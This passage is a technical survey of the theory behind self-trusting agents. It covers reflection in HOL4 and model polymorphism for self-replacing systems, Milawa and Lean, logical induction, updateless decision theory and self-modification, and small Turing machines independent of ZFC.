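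HOL is stronger than PA and weaker than ZFC. It can use sets of numbers to define truth for arithmetic and prove that every theorem of PA is true, and it can use sets of sets of numbers to do the same for second-order arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues note that the semantics of HOL needs only Zermelo's original axioms, which omit replacement. ZFC proves that the set V_(ω·2) satisfies these axioms, so it proves that HOL is consistent. A parent agent that uses ZFC could therefore approve a successor that uses HOL.

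### Soundness without consistency

Kumar and colleagues' semantics for HOL assigns a non-empty set to each type and a member of that set to each expression of the type. A model is a choice of these meanings that makes the axioms true. They used HOL4 to prove that every theorem of HOL is true in all its models.

This does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the result does not imply that HOL is consistent. If HOL had no models, every sentence would be true in all of them, and the result would hold trivially. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that it has a model. Kumar and colleagues used a universe of finite sets to prove in HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. For full HOL, they explicitly assumed that a large enough universe of sets exists.

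To infer φ from "φ is provable", Fallenstein and Kumar had to add such an assumption and then connect truth in a model with truth outside it.

### Inner and outer HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar call the formalised logic inner HOL and the logic of HOL4 itself outer HOL. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model of inner HOL. But a model could give the symbols in φ unusual meanings, so they needed a model in which φ means the same as it does in outer HOL.

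The construction begins with a type µ large enough to serve as a universe of sets. Each type that φ uses is given a one-to-one map from its members to the members of some set in µ. For most types the choice of map is arbitrary. The number 5, for instance, can correspond to any member of the set, as long as no other number does. Truth values and functions need particular counterparts, because the semantics of HOL prescribes how to represent them.

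A program then works through φ from its smallest parts upwards, proving that each part's value in the model is the counterpart of its value in outer HOL. For example, if φ contains x + 1, the program proves that the model's value for "x + 1" is the counterpart of the number x + 1, provided the model's value for "x" is the counterpart of x. For user-defined constants, the program repeats the definitions in inner HOL and adjusts the model to fit them.

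According to MIRI, polymorphism caused the most important difficulty that the earlier theory had not made obvious. A list-length function, for instance, works for lists of any type, so it has infinitely many versions. The program adjusts the model only for the finitely many versions that φ uses, and labels the counterparts of each type to distinguish the versions. It has about 1,800 lines of code, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

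### From provable to true

For a sentence φ without type variables, the program produces this theorem of outer HOL:

If µ is an inaccessible cardinal larger than ind, and inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

Here a "cardinal" is the number of members a type has. Every set in µ has fewer members than µ itself, so µ has no counterpart in the model and cannot appear in the sentence φ. The program can produce the theorem even when φ is false. In that case, if a suitable µ exists, the theorem shows that inner HOL does not prove φ.

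For any formula φ with a number variable, the program also proves that, for every number v, if inner HOL proves φ(v), then φ(v) holds. This is the reflection schema that a parent agent needs in order to trust a successor's proofs.

Fallenstein and Kumar note that their assumption is strictly stronger than necessary. A universe like V_(ω·2) is enough for HOL, while an inaccessible cardinal gives a model of all of ZFC. They chose this assumption because set theorists have long studied it. The HOL4 formalisation uses its own list of set-theoretic axioms, and a proof that an inaccessible cardinal satisfies them gives some assurance that the list contains no mistake. They left the search for an exactly equivalent assumption to later work.

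### An operating system that replaces itself

Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but can replace itself with an updated version. It installs an update only if the update comes with a suitable proof. Fallenstein and Kumar consider two versions of this requirement.

In the simple version, the proof must show that the update is safe until the next replacement. The update must also either leave the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged or remove it. A designer can verify this system by showing once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. Every later version either uses the same checker or can no longer replace itself, so this argument covers them all.

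The general version also allows updates that change the replacement mechanism. The proof must then show that the update and everything it might later install are safe. The reflection principle is not enough for this. The designer of the first system assumes an inaccessible cardinal in outer HOL. The safety proof for an update with an equally general mechanism needs the same assumption, but it must be written in inner HOL, which has only the ordinary axioms.

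One could put the assumption into the sentence itself and prove "if there is an inaccessible cardinal, the update is safe". But to conclude from this proof that the update is safe, the designer needs a model of inner HOL that contains an inaccessible cardinal, and so must assume a second, larger one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the outer assumption must always be stronger than the inner one.

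### One cardinal for each update

Fallenstein and Kumar count the cardinals with a formula, LCA:

- LCA 0 µ means that µ is at least as large as ind.
- LCA (n + 1) µ means that µ is inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q for which LCA n Q holds.

So for n above 0, LCA n µ means that there are n inaccessible cardinals nested inside one another, of which µ is the largest. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, together with any updates it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Their program proves the following for every v:

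If inner HOL proves "for every t, if LCA t µ then Safe(t, v)", then Safe(t, v) holds for every t such that LCA (t + 1) µ holds.

The general system installs v only if it has a proof of the sentence in quotation marks. The designer can show that the first system, v0, satisfies this sentence itself:

1. Safe(0, v0) holds because the designer has verified everything in v0 apart from the replacement mechanism.
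2. For t + 1 updates, assume LCA (t + 1) µ. Any update v that v0 permits comes with the required proof, so Safe(t, v) holds by the theorem above.
3. Since every permitted update is safe for t further updates, v0 is safe for t + 1.
4. So for every t, if LCA t µ then Safe(t, v0).

Whoever writes an update can use the same argument in inner HOL, so v0 can install a version whose replacement mechanism is as general as its own.

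With three updates, for example, the designer assumes three nested cardinals. The largest provides a model that contains the other two, and in this model the proof for v1 shows that v1 is safe for two updates. That proof uses the larger remaining cardinal in the same way to show that v2 is safe for one update. The proof for v2 uses the last cardinal to show that v3 is safe until it is replaced.

Each update thus requires assuming one more cardinal, but running the system uses up none, because the proof for v0 covers every t at once. Parametric polymorphism works similarly in arithmetic, where a proof about the number κ justifies a conclusion about κ − 1. Fallenstein and Kumar call their method model polymorphism because it may use a different model for each t.

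To conclude that v0 is safe forever, the designer must assume LCA t µ for every t. A Mahlo cardinal κ satisfies this because there are κ inaccessible cardinals below it, which is more than any finite number. ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal therefore proves that HOL has a model in which the assumption holds for every t. A Mahlo cardinal is again more than necessary, since an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals below it would be enough.

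Model polymorphism still restricts what an update's safety proof can assume. The proof has to work for every t, including 0. LCA 0 µ only requires µ to be at least as large as ind, so µ can be ind itself, and ordinary HOL must already prove Safe(0, v). Suppose an update searches for a contradiction in ZFC and overwrites the file if it finds one. This update is harmless if ZFC is consistent, but HOL cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the system does not install the update.

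A designer can relax the restriction by replacing LCA t µ with LCA (t + n) µ, for some fixed n. The argument for v0 still works, and every later version can use n inaccessible cardinals in its proofs. With n = 1, the update that searches for a contradiction in ZFC becomes acceptable. But for any fixed n, other harmless updates require still stronger axioms.

### Milawa

Another proof assistant, Milawa, can also replace its own proof checker, but needs no large cardinals to do so. Its logic covers natural numbers, symbols, lists and recursive functions on them. To define a recursive function, a user assigns an ordinal below ε0 to each input and proves that the ordinal falls with every recursive call. The function that counts the steps of a Goodstein sequence meets this condition, so Milawa can prove that the function always halts, which PA cannot. According to Kumar and colleagues, Milawa's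 logic is still weaker than HOL.

The Milawa theorem prover starts with a simple checker that accepts only very small proof steps, then replaces it with a series of more powerful ones (Davis and Myreen, 2015, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*). The level 2 checker accepts whole steps of propositional logic, and the level 11 checker accepts the high-level commands that people use to write proofs. The current checker has to accept each new one before being replaced.

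Before approving a new checker, Milawa requires a proof that the checker is conservative, meaning the old checker could already prove everything the new one accepts. The basic checker has about 800 lines and the full prover about 100,000, according to slides by Myreen and Davis (2011). The proofs that lead from one to the other contain 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes.

Löb's theorem does not prevent these replacements, because they do not require a proof in Milawa that the old checker's theorems are true. The requirement concerns only what the two checkers accept, and one meets it by showing how to expand every new kind of proof step into steps that the old checker accepts. Each replacement leaves the set of theorems unchanged, so any number of replacements can follow one another without loss of strength.

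The requirement assumes that the old logic has no false Σ1 theorems. Suppose the new checker accepts a proof of φ. The old logic then proves the Σ1 sentence "the old checker accepts some proof of φ". If this sentence were false, φ would be a new theorem. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by proving in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound. They needed no large-cardinal assumption because HOL can describe a model of the weaker logic.

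An agent could use Milawa's rule to speed up its proof checker without giving up any axioms. But it could not prove in its own theory that a successor acting on the new checker's theorems would achieve the goal. The truth of those theorems can be proved only in the designer's stronger theory. An agent with a special rule permitting successors that use its own axioms has the same limitation.

Conservativity also excludes new axioms, even true ones. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would instead require a proof that every sentence the new checker accepts is true. This version could accept a checker that proves more than the old one.

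Fallenstein and Kumar describe a rule in the proof assistant Nuprl that infers φ from "φ is provable". Each use of this rule has a level, and the proof of φ may use the rule only at lower levels. These levels resemble the successive agents on the ladder of reflection schemas.

| Method | What an update or proof must satisfy | What the method forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged replacement mechanism | It is safe until the next replacement. | Any change to the checker or to the rule for updates, other than removing them |
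| Model polymorphism | For every t, t nested cardinals imply that it is safe for t updates. | Updates whose safety until the next replacement is not provable in HOL, or in HOL with n inaccessible cardinals if the designer allows this |
| Milawa | The new checker proves nothing new. | New axioms |
| Nuprl's reflection rule | Each use of the rule relies only on uses at lower levels. | Reflection on proofs at the same level |

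### Lean and other strong logics

Lean, a newer proof assistant, already has much of the strength of large-cardinal axioms in its basic logic. Its types belong to universes, and each universe is a member of the next. The lowest universe contains propositions, and the one above it contains ordinary types such as the natural numbers. In the usual set-theoretic model, each universe above the lowest is a stage V_κ of the hierarchy of sets, where κ is inaccessible if the proof requires it.

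In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro recalls his earlier proof that Lean is consistent if ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every finite n. Benjamin Werner had proved the converse in 1997 by constructing models of these set theories in the same kind of type theory. Lean and this family of set theories are therefore equiconsistent, meaning that if either is consistent, so is the other.

Equiconsistency alone does not show that Lean's theorems about numbers are true. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino point out that ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) are also equiconsistent, but a proof in the second theory would persuade hardly anyone. In 2026 they proved that Lean has exactly the same theorems of second-order arithmetic as ZFC plus an axiom, for each finite n, that there are n inaccessible cardinals. If Lean proves the twin prime conjecture, for example, then so does this set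 theory.

Their proof has two directions:

- Suppose the set theory proves a sentence. The proof uses only finitely many axioms, so some number n of inaccessible cardinals is enough. Werner's method represents sets in Lean as trees, whose branches stand for their members, and gives a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. The natural numbers in this model match Lean's own natural numbers, and so do the sets of numbers. The sentence is therefore a theorem of Lean. Bresolin and Mamino checked this matching in Lean itself.
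- Suppose Lean proves a sentence. The proof uses only finitely many universes, so ZFC with enough inaccessible cardinals can construct Carneiro's model for it. The natural numbers in this model match those of set theory, so the set theory proves the sentence.

The model's natural numbers must match Lean's own, because Lean can also construct a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), whose "natural numbers" include a code for a contradiction in ZFC. Lean's own natural numbers include no such code, since Lean proves Con(ZFC).

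An agent that used Lean's logic would resemble an agent at level ω of the reflection hierarchy. It could approve a successor limited to any fixed number of universes, because the rest of the logic provides a model for that fragment. By Löb's theorem, it could not approve a successor with all of Lean's universes.

Some proof assistants need still larger cardinals for their standard models. Mizar uses Tarski–Grothendieck set theory, in which every set belongs to a universe closed under the usual operations on sets. Brown, Kaliszyk and Pąk (2019) state that this theory has a model if there is a 2-inaccessible cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal that is a limit of smaller inaccessible cardinals. Agda lets users define a type and a function on that type at the same time. Carneiro remarks in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that models with such types need Mahlo cardinals.

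| Proof assistant | Sufficient for a standard model |
|---|---|
| HOL4 and HOL Light | The stage V_(ω·2) |
| Lean | n inaccessible cardinals, where n depends on the universes used |
| Mizar | A 2-inaccessible cardinal |
| Agda, with the definitions just described | A Mahlo cardinal |

The table gives only upper bounds on what these logics can prove, since a weak theory can also have a large model.

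A theorem proved in a strong logic may not need all of that logic's strength. Kevin Buzzard, who is formalising a proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean, insists in another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that Andrew Wiles's original proof did not use inaccessible cardinals. Buzzard's version will still be in a logic that has their strength. He reports that Carneiro has considered processing Lean proofs automatically to show that they don't need these cardinals, but that this is hard because universes appear everywhere. In a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute, Carneiro also discussed a tool for checking whether Lean proofs can be replayed in ZFC. Without such a tool, an agent whose base theory is ZFC cannot simply adopt Lean's theorems.

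### Errors in the checker

An agent relies on its axioms and on a proof checker. If the checker has a bug, the agent may act on a false sentence that its axioms do not imply.

Carneiro found such an error in Lean while trying to prove that a faster way of simplifying expressions was correct. Lean stored a number with each expression, in a fixed-size field, to record which variables the expression contained. In an extremely deeply nested expression, the number became too large for the field, and Lean treated the expression as if it had no variables. This made it possible to prove that two different universes were equal. Lean's developers have since fixed the error.

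Carneiro also wrote a second checker for Lean, in Lean itself. It can check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about an hour, compared with 45 minutes for the original checker. He has verified most of the part that checks individual expressions, but not yet the parts that deal with inductive types or add new definitions. His original soundness proof for Lean's logic does not cover all the features of the current version, Lean 4, although later work by Sebastian Ullrich deals with some of the missing ones. These gaps also affect Bresolin and Mamino's theorem, because it relies on Carneiro's original description of the logic.

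Verification has gone further for HOL. Kumar and colleagues produced a verified version of the kernel of HOL Light, the small part of the program through which every proof must pass. They wrote its functions in HOL and proved that these functions follow the rules of the logic. They then translated the functions automatically into CakeML, a programming language with a formal semantics, and obtained a proof that each translation was correct. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, by Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, later extended this work to constants that have different definitions for different types.

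Davis and Myreen verified Milawa's kernel down to the machine code. Their theorem covers the 1,700 lines of the kernel and 8,200 lines of machine code that run it. It leaves out a 200-line program that allocates memory, and it assumes that the processor works as specified.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a verified prover might one day check the proof of its own correctness. They add that this check would not rule out an error, because a faulty prover might accept a faulty proof about itself.

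## 2013 to 2026: base theories for agents that assign probabilities to sentences

All the agents described so far act only on proofs. Many mathematicians, however, are confident that the twin prime conjecture is true, although nobody has proved it. An agent could likewise give each sentence a probability and choose the action with the highest expected utility. It would still need a base theory to determine which sentences eventually become certain.

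Ordinary probability theory is little help here because it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of a claim that has probability 1. Researchers first studied an ideal reasoner that does this and can also refer to its own probabilities. They later found an algorithm for reasoners that need time to discover what follows from their axioms.

### A theory that mentions its own probabilities

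By Tarski's theorem, neither PA nor ZFC can define truth for all its own sentences. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz replaced truth with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

Their reasoner assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the conditions that make such an assignment coherent:

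- Every tautology has probability 1.
- Every contradiction has probability 0.
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

The axioms of the base theory also get probability 1. The language contains a symbol for P, so the reasoner can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities.

P cannot give probability 1 to exactly the true statements of the form "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b", although this would be ideal. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the reasoner is certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) is 1, a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is less than 1, which is false.

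The approximate reflection principle keeps only one direction. If P(φ) lies strictly between the fractions a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". The 2013 paper proves that a coherent P with this property exists for any consistent base theory that can code sentences and fractions, so PA and ZFC qualify.

The reasoner therefore knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not always exactly. Suppose a sentence H is equivalent to "P(H) < 1/2". If P(H) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of H, making P(H) equal to 1. If P(H) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that H is false, making P(H) equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) is exactly 1/2, but the reasoner cannot tell whether P(H) is slightly less.

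The proof shows that P exists without giving a way to compute it. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the early draft, a reader objected that nobody had shown how to define P in the original language. The reader also found that the draft's principle covered too few sentences, so a P with only the values 0 and 1 could satisfy it. The reply accepted this correction and promised a new version. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses Christiano's question of whether a formula without the extra symbol could define a distribution that is reflective about that formula.

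### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. One can see why by replacing "A is provable" with "P(A) is at least 1 − a", for some small a, and repeating the derivation of Löb's theorem.

The counterparts of P1 and P2 hold. A proved sentence has probability 1, and if A → B and A are both nearly certain, so is B, with an error no larger than the sum of theirs. P3 has only a weaker counterpart. If P(A) is at least 1 − a, the reasoner can be certain only that P(A) is at least 1 − a − b, for each positive b. The derivation then yields its conclusion for a slightly stricter threshold than the one in the definition of the self-referential sentence, so the remaining steps don't follow.

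A direct counterexample also shows that Löb's theorem fails when "provable" is replaced by "has probability at least 0.9". Suppose a consistent theory proves that P(⊥) + P(¬⊥) = 1 and that P(¬⊥) > 0.1. It then proves that P(⊥) < 0.9, so it also proves "if P(⊥) ≥ 0.9, then ⊥", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for this kind of confidence, the theory would prove ⊥.

Such a theory can thus prove that no contradiction has high probability, but this does not prove that its axioms are consistent. A consistency proof would also require the theory to prove that all its theorems have probability at least 0.9. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of the usual kind can prove both claims about probability.

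Without Löb's theorem, some sentences are no longer settled. Löb's theorem implies that "this sentence is provable" is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers the probabilistic version, "this sentence is probably true". The reflection principle allows it to have probability 1 or probability 0.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a computable method for assigning probabilities to sentences. A slow program lists theorems of the base theory day by day. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner revises the probability it assigns to each sentence.

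Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Traders buy and sell at the published prices, and each must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader's possible gains and losses are calculated over every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains do not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits the market.

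Suppose an inductor over PA priced Con(ZFC) at 60 cents and Con(PA) at 40 cents every day. PA proves that Con(ZFC) implies Con(PA). Once that implication appears on the inductor's list of theorems, a trader could sell a share in Con(ZFC) and buy one in Con(PA) each day, gaining 20 cents without risk. The prices must therefore change, even if neither sentence is ever proved.

The algorithm sets each day's prices so that a combination of all the traders can gain almost nothing. This is possible because the definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, traders could buy a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so no price would prevent them from profiting. With continuous orders, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between, and Brouwer's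 fixed-point theorem provides suitable prices for all sentences at once.

The base theory has to meet these conditions:

- It is consistent.
- A program can list its axioms.
- For results about programs and about the inductor itself, it can represent computable functions. This means that for every program that halts on all inputs, there is a formula with which the theory proves the correct output for each input, and proves that no other output is correct.

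PA qualifies because it can code and check computations, and ZFC qualifies because it can carry out PA's reasoning in ω. Even Robinson arithmetic (Q) is strong enough. The conditions don't require soundness, so the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA) qualifies too.

### Asking a PA inductor about ZFC

Con(ZFC) is a sentence of arithmetic, so an inductor over PA can assign it a probability. From here on, we assume that ZFC is consistent and has no false Σ1 theorems.

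One bounded question is whether ZFC has a proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols, where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. There is no such proof for any n, and PA can prove this for each n by checking all proofs up to that length. The check may take far longer than n days, but the inductor's probability on day n that there is no such proof still approaches 1 as n grows.

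This follows from a general result that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems quickly, the inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs are extremely long. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences below their eventual value of $1 and profit without limit. The inductor learns the bounded consistency of PA in the same way.

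An algorithm that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would also pass this test. But if a program can quickly generate a sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are too long to find by day n.

PA neither proves nor refutes the unbounded sentence Con(ZFC), and Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability of any such sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The probability is the price of a share in the sentence, and it cannot fall to 0 because a trader with $1 could exploit the drop. The trader would spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. Since PA never refutes Con(ZFC), the trader's possible gains would be unlimited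 while it risked only $1. A trader that sells shares in the same way keeps the price from reaching $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if PA doesn't refute a sentence, its limiting probability is at least C/2^k, where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence and C is a positive constant. If PA doesn't prove the sentence, the limit is at most 1 − C/2^k. These bounds leave a wide range, and nothing guarantees that the probability of Con(ZFC) ends up high. Checking more ZFC proofs doesn't help in the limit, because the inductor is already certain, for each n, that no ZFC proof of length at most n yields a contradiction. The remaining probability that ZFC is inconsistent comes from models of PA in which a nonstandard number codes a contradiction.

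Goodstein's theorem is a similar case. PA proves that each particular Goodstein sequence ends, so an inductor over PA soon assigns a high probability to the nth sequence ending, but its probability that all of them end does not converge to 1. For an inductor over ZFC, that probability does converge to 1, because ZFC proves the theorem. The table shows the limiting probabilities for three inductors.

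| Sentence | Over PA | Over ZFC | Over PA + ¬Con(PA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols, on day n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0, on day n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 | Strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Con(PA) | Strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Con(ZFC) | Strictly between 0 and 1 | Strictly between 0 and 1 | 0 |

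The last column contains zeros because PA proves that both Goodstein's theorem and Con(ZFC) imply Con(PA).

A designer can move an inductor to a stronger theory by conditioning, which means replacing P(φ) with the probability of φ given some new axiom. Conditioning an inductor over PA on Con(ZFC) gives a logical inductor over PA + Con(ZFC). The same method works for infinitely many axioms if they are consistent with PA and a program can list them quickly. The inductor over PA gives positive probability to all such axioms holding together, so it can treat PA with its reflection schema as a hypothesis. But it also gives positive probability to PA + ¬Con(PA).

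### What an inductor expects of a program that never halts

In the earlier example, an agent with PA + ¬Con(PA) as its base theory waited forever for 2,000 coins because it had proved that a program searching PA for a contradiction would halt. An inductor over PA also assigns some probability to the program halting. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program never halts, then for every computable function f, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the program halting within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows.

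This result holds even for an inductor over PA + ¬Con(PA), which becomes certain that the program halts but learns not to expect it to halt by any computable deadline. Such an agent can learn to take the 1,000 coins next week if the coins lose value with time, but it still prefers to wait if it doesn't care when they arrive. False Σ1 theorems are therefore less dangerous for an agent with discounted goals, provided it has had enough time to learn.

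### Trusting later beliefs

A logical inductor over ZFC can trust the later beliefs of an inductor over ZFC, so it does not need to switch to a weaker theory. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least about p. The exact theorem is about sequences of sentences and holds in the limit. It allows an exception for sentences like "my probability for this sentence on day m will be below 1/2", where the inductor can know that its later self will be wrong.

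A logical inductor, however, doesn't choose actions. Demski and colleagues study agents that do, and ask when such an agent would prefer to change its own later decisions. They use two versions of updateless decision theory, neither of which requires proofs about a successor.

The first version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy before it observes anything. If utility depends only on what the agent does, and not on whether it modified itself to do it, then for every policy with self-modification there is an equally good policy without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and has no later choices to trust, whereas the Vingean principle requires a parent to trust choices it cannot predict.

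The second version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately, as the best response to the current observation according to its initial beliefs. It can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent twice chooses between a green and a red button, with no memory of the first choice. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red.

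Demski and colleagues' main theorem rules out such cases by assumption. It also allows each self-modification to change only one other decision, and not to force any further modification. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A modification that forces a certain later action is worth no more than an ordinary action that looks the same from outside, given that the agent would take the later action anyway.
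2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later.
3. The agent expects its own way of choosing the later action to do at least as well as that combination.
4. The agent knows that it will choose the later action in this way.
5. So some ordinary action is at least as good as the modification.

The agent does not need to know which later action it will choose, but step 3 requires it to estimate that action's value as accurately as if it did. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They regard the assumption as close to a violation of the Vingean principle, and call their results mathematical sketches. They also conclude only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so it may be indifferent.

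Combining these theorems with logical induction raises further problems. UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, and an inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. UDT also has to consider every belief state the agent might later reach, but a sentence describing a whole belief state is too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability by the time the agent reaches that state. Sam Eisenstat has proposed rules for such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that such rules, with some further conditions, will lead to a better theorem.

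### Whether the base theory still matters

No theorem in *Understanding Trust* mentions a base theory. An inductor over PA can form sensible expectations about programs whose behaviour PA cannot prove in general. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of sentences, and PA proves all of them or disproves all of them, then inductors over PA and ZFC both learn the right answers. An agent that cares about the next thousand years may therefore have little reason to prefer ZFC.

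The choice matters more for goals without a time limit. Suppose an agent will start the Goodstein machine only if it is 99.9% sure that the bell will ring infinitely often. An agent using ZFC eventually becomes sure enough, but with PA its probability may settle at 60% however long it thinks. The theory's language also limits which claims can have probabilities. An inductor over PA assigns none to claims about arbitrary sets of policies until a designer adds symbols for them.

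A mistaken axiom still does harm, because the inductor becomes certain of everything the axiom implies. An inconsistent theory is worse, because once the listed theorems contradict one another, no assignment of truth values fits them all. No trader can then count as making a profit, so every sequence of prices, even a useless one, meets the definition of a logical inductor. A designer who adds a large-cardinal axiom therefore still has to judge whether the resulting theory is consistent.

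The limits also guarantee little about any particular day. Replacing all the prices on day 23 with 0 still leaves a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on how long it takes to learn a pattern, and they call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. Two inductors that agree in the limit might disagree for as long as anyone uses them, and a theory with shorter proofs could settle some questions much sooner.

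### How much of the Löbian obstacle remains

Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle matters now. Demski and colleagues think theorems about trust could be much simpler in probabilistic reasoning, where the obstacle is absent. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, however, did not present it as resolved. Some critics doubt that the obstacle was ever a good reason to study probabilistic logic. They point out that people predict their own behaviour despite Löb's theorem, and that engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for every program.

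These examples show that useful predictions and proofs are possible, but neither involves an agent that must prove the soundness of its own axioms. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a reply in which a member of MIRI agreed that advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be based on logic. He or she defended the research by arguing that any general intelligence will face problems whose consequences it cannot fully work out.

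The obstacle remains for systems that require proofs. If an operating system installs an update only with a proof that it is safe, a high probability of safety is not enough unless the designer changes the rule.

Agents can also lose something when Löb's theorem fails, since FairBots rely on it to cooperate. A possible replacement is Payor's lemma. Write □A for "P(A) is at least 0.9", and suppose that a theory proves □(□A → A) → A. If it also proves that a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that provably implies it, it can prove A:

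1. A → (□A → A), by logic.
2. □A → □(□A → A), from line 1.
3. □A → A, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□A → A), because line 3 is a theorem and so has probability 1.
5. A, from line 4 and the assumption.

The argument doesn't depend on P3, so it holds even though the reasoner is slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they are at least 90% confident of □A → A, where A is the statement that both cooperate. If they have the same probabilities and theory, the lemma implies that both cooperate.

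## 2016 to 2026: what stronger axioms change for real programs

If a program without input halts, even Robinson arithmetic (Q) can prove it by calculating the run step by step. So a theory can only fail to settle programs that run forever. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example for each consistent theory, a program that searches the theory's proofs for a contradiction. The program never halts, but the theory can't prove this. Since 2016 people have competed to build the smallest such programs, and others have settled the behaviour of every program below a certain size.

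### A program that ZFC cannot settle

Both groups measure the size of programs written as Turing machines. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of finitely many states. The state and the symbol in the current cell determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. All the machines below start on a tape of zeros, so no part of the program can be stored in the input, and the number of states is a fair measure of the program's size.

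Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, described a machine Z with 7,910 states that runs forever, as far as anyone knows, although ZFC cannot prove this if ZFC is consistent. Z tests a statement by Harvey Friedman about certain graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. Each node is a set of at most k fractions. Whether an edge joins two nodes depends only on how their fractions are ordered relative to each other. Friedman's statement is that for all positive whole numbers k, n and r, every such graph has a list of r nodes with these properties:

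- Take the r nodes together with the nodes obtained by adding 1 to all their non-negative numbers. No edge joins any two of these.
- For each i with (8kni)! no larger than r, consider the nodes whose numbers all come from the first i nodes on the list or from 0 to n. Each of them is among the first (8kni)! nodes on the list, or has an edge to one of those that comes before it in a fixed ordering.
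- No numerator or denominator in the list exceeds (8knr)!.

The last limit is 8!, or 40,320, when k, n and r are all 1, and 64!, which has 90 digits, when they are all 2. Because of these limits, a finite search can check each case, so the statement is Π1. Z halts if it finds a case that fails.

Friedman's statement is equivalent to the consistency of SRP, which is ZFC plus some large-cardinal axioms weaker than a measurable cardinal. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman has not published a proof of the result that Z relies on. Aaronson also acknowledges in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that one must assume SRP is consistent to conclude that Z runs forever. If Z halted, SRP would be inconsistent, but ZFC might still be consistent.

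Running Z provides almost no evidence about whether it will ever halt. Aaronson reports that it had not halted after about a day. But a machine built with the same tools to test whether every perfect square is less than 5 took more than an hour to reach 9.

A direct translation of the test would have needed 340,943 states. Z instead writes a compact program on its tape and then interprets it, so the states that carry out each command appear only once, however often the program uses that command.

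### From 7,910 states to 215

Later builders returned to the simpler idea of searching for a contradiction in set theory itself. BusyBeaverWiki lists these steps, among others:

| Date | States | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Yedidia and Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
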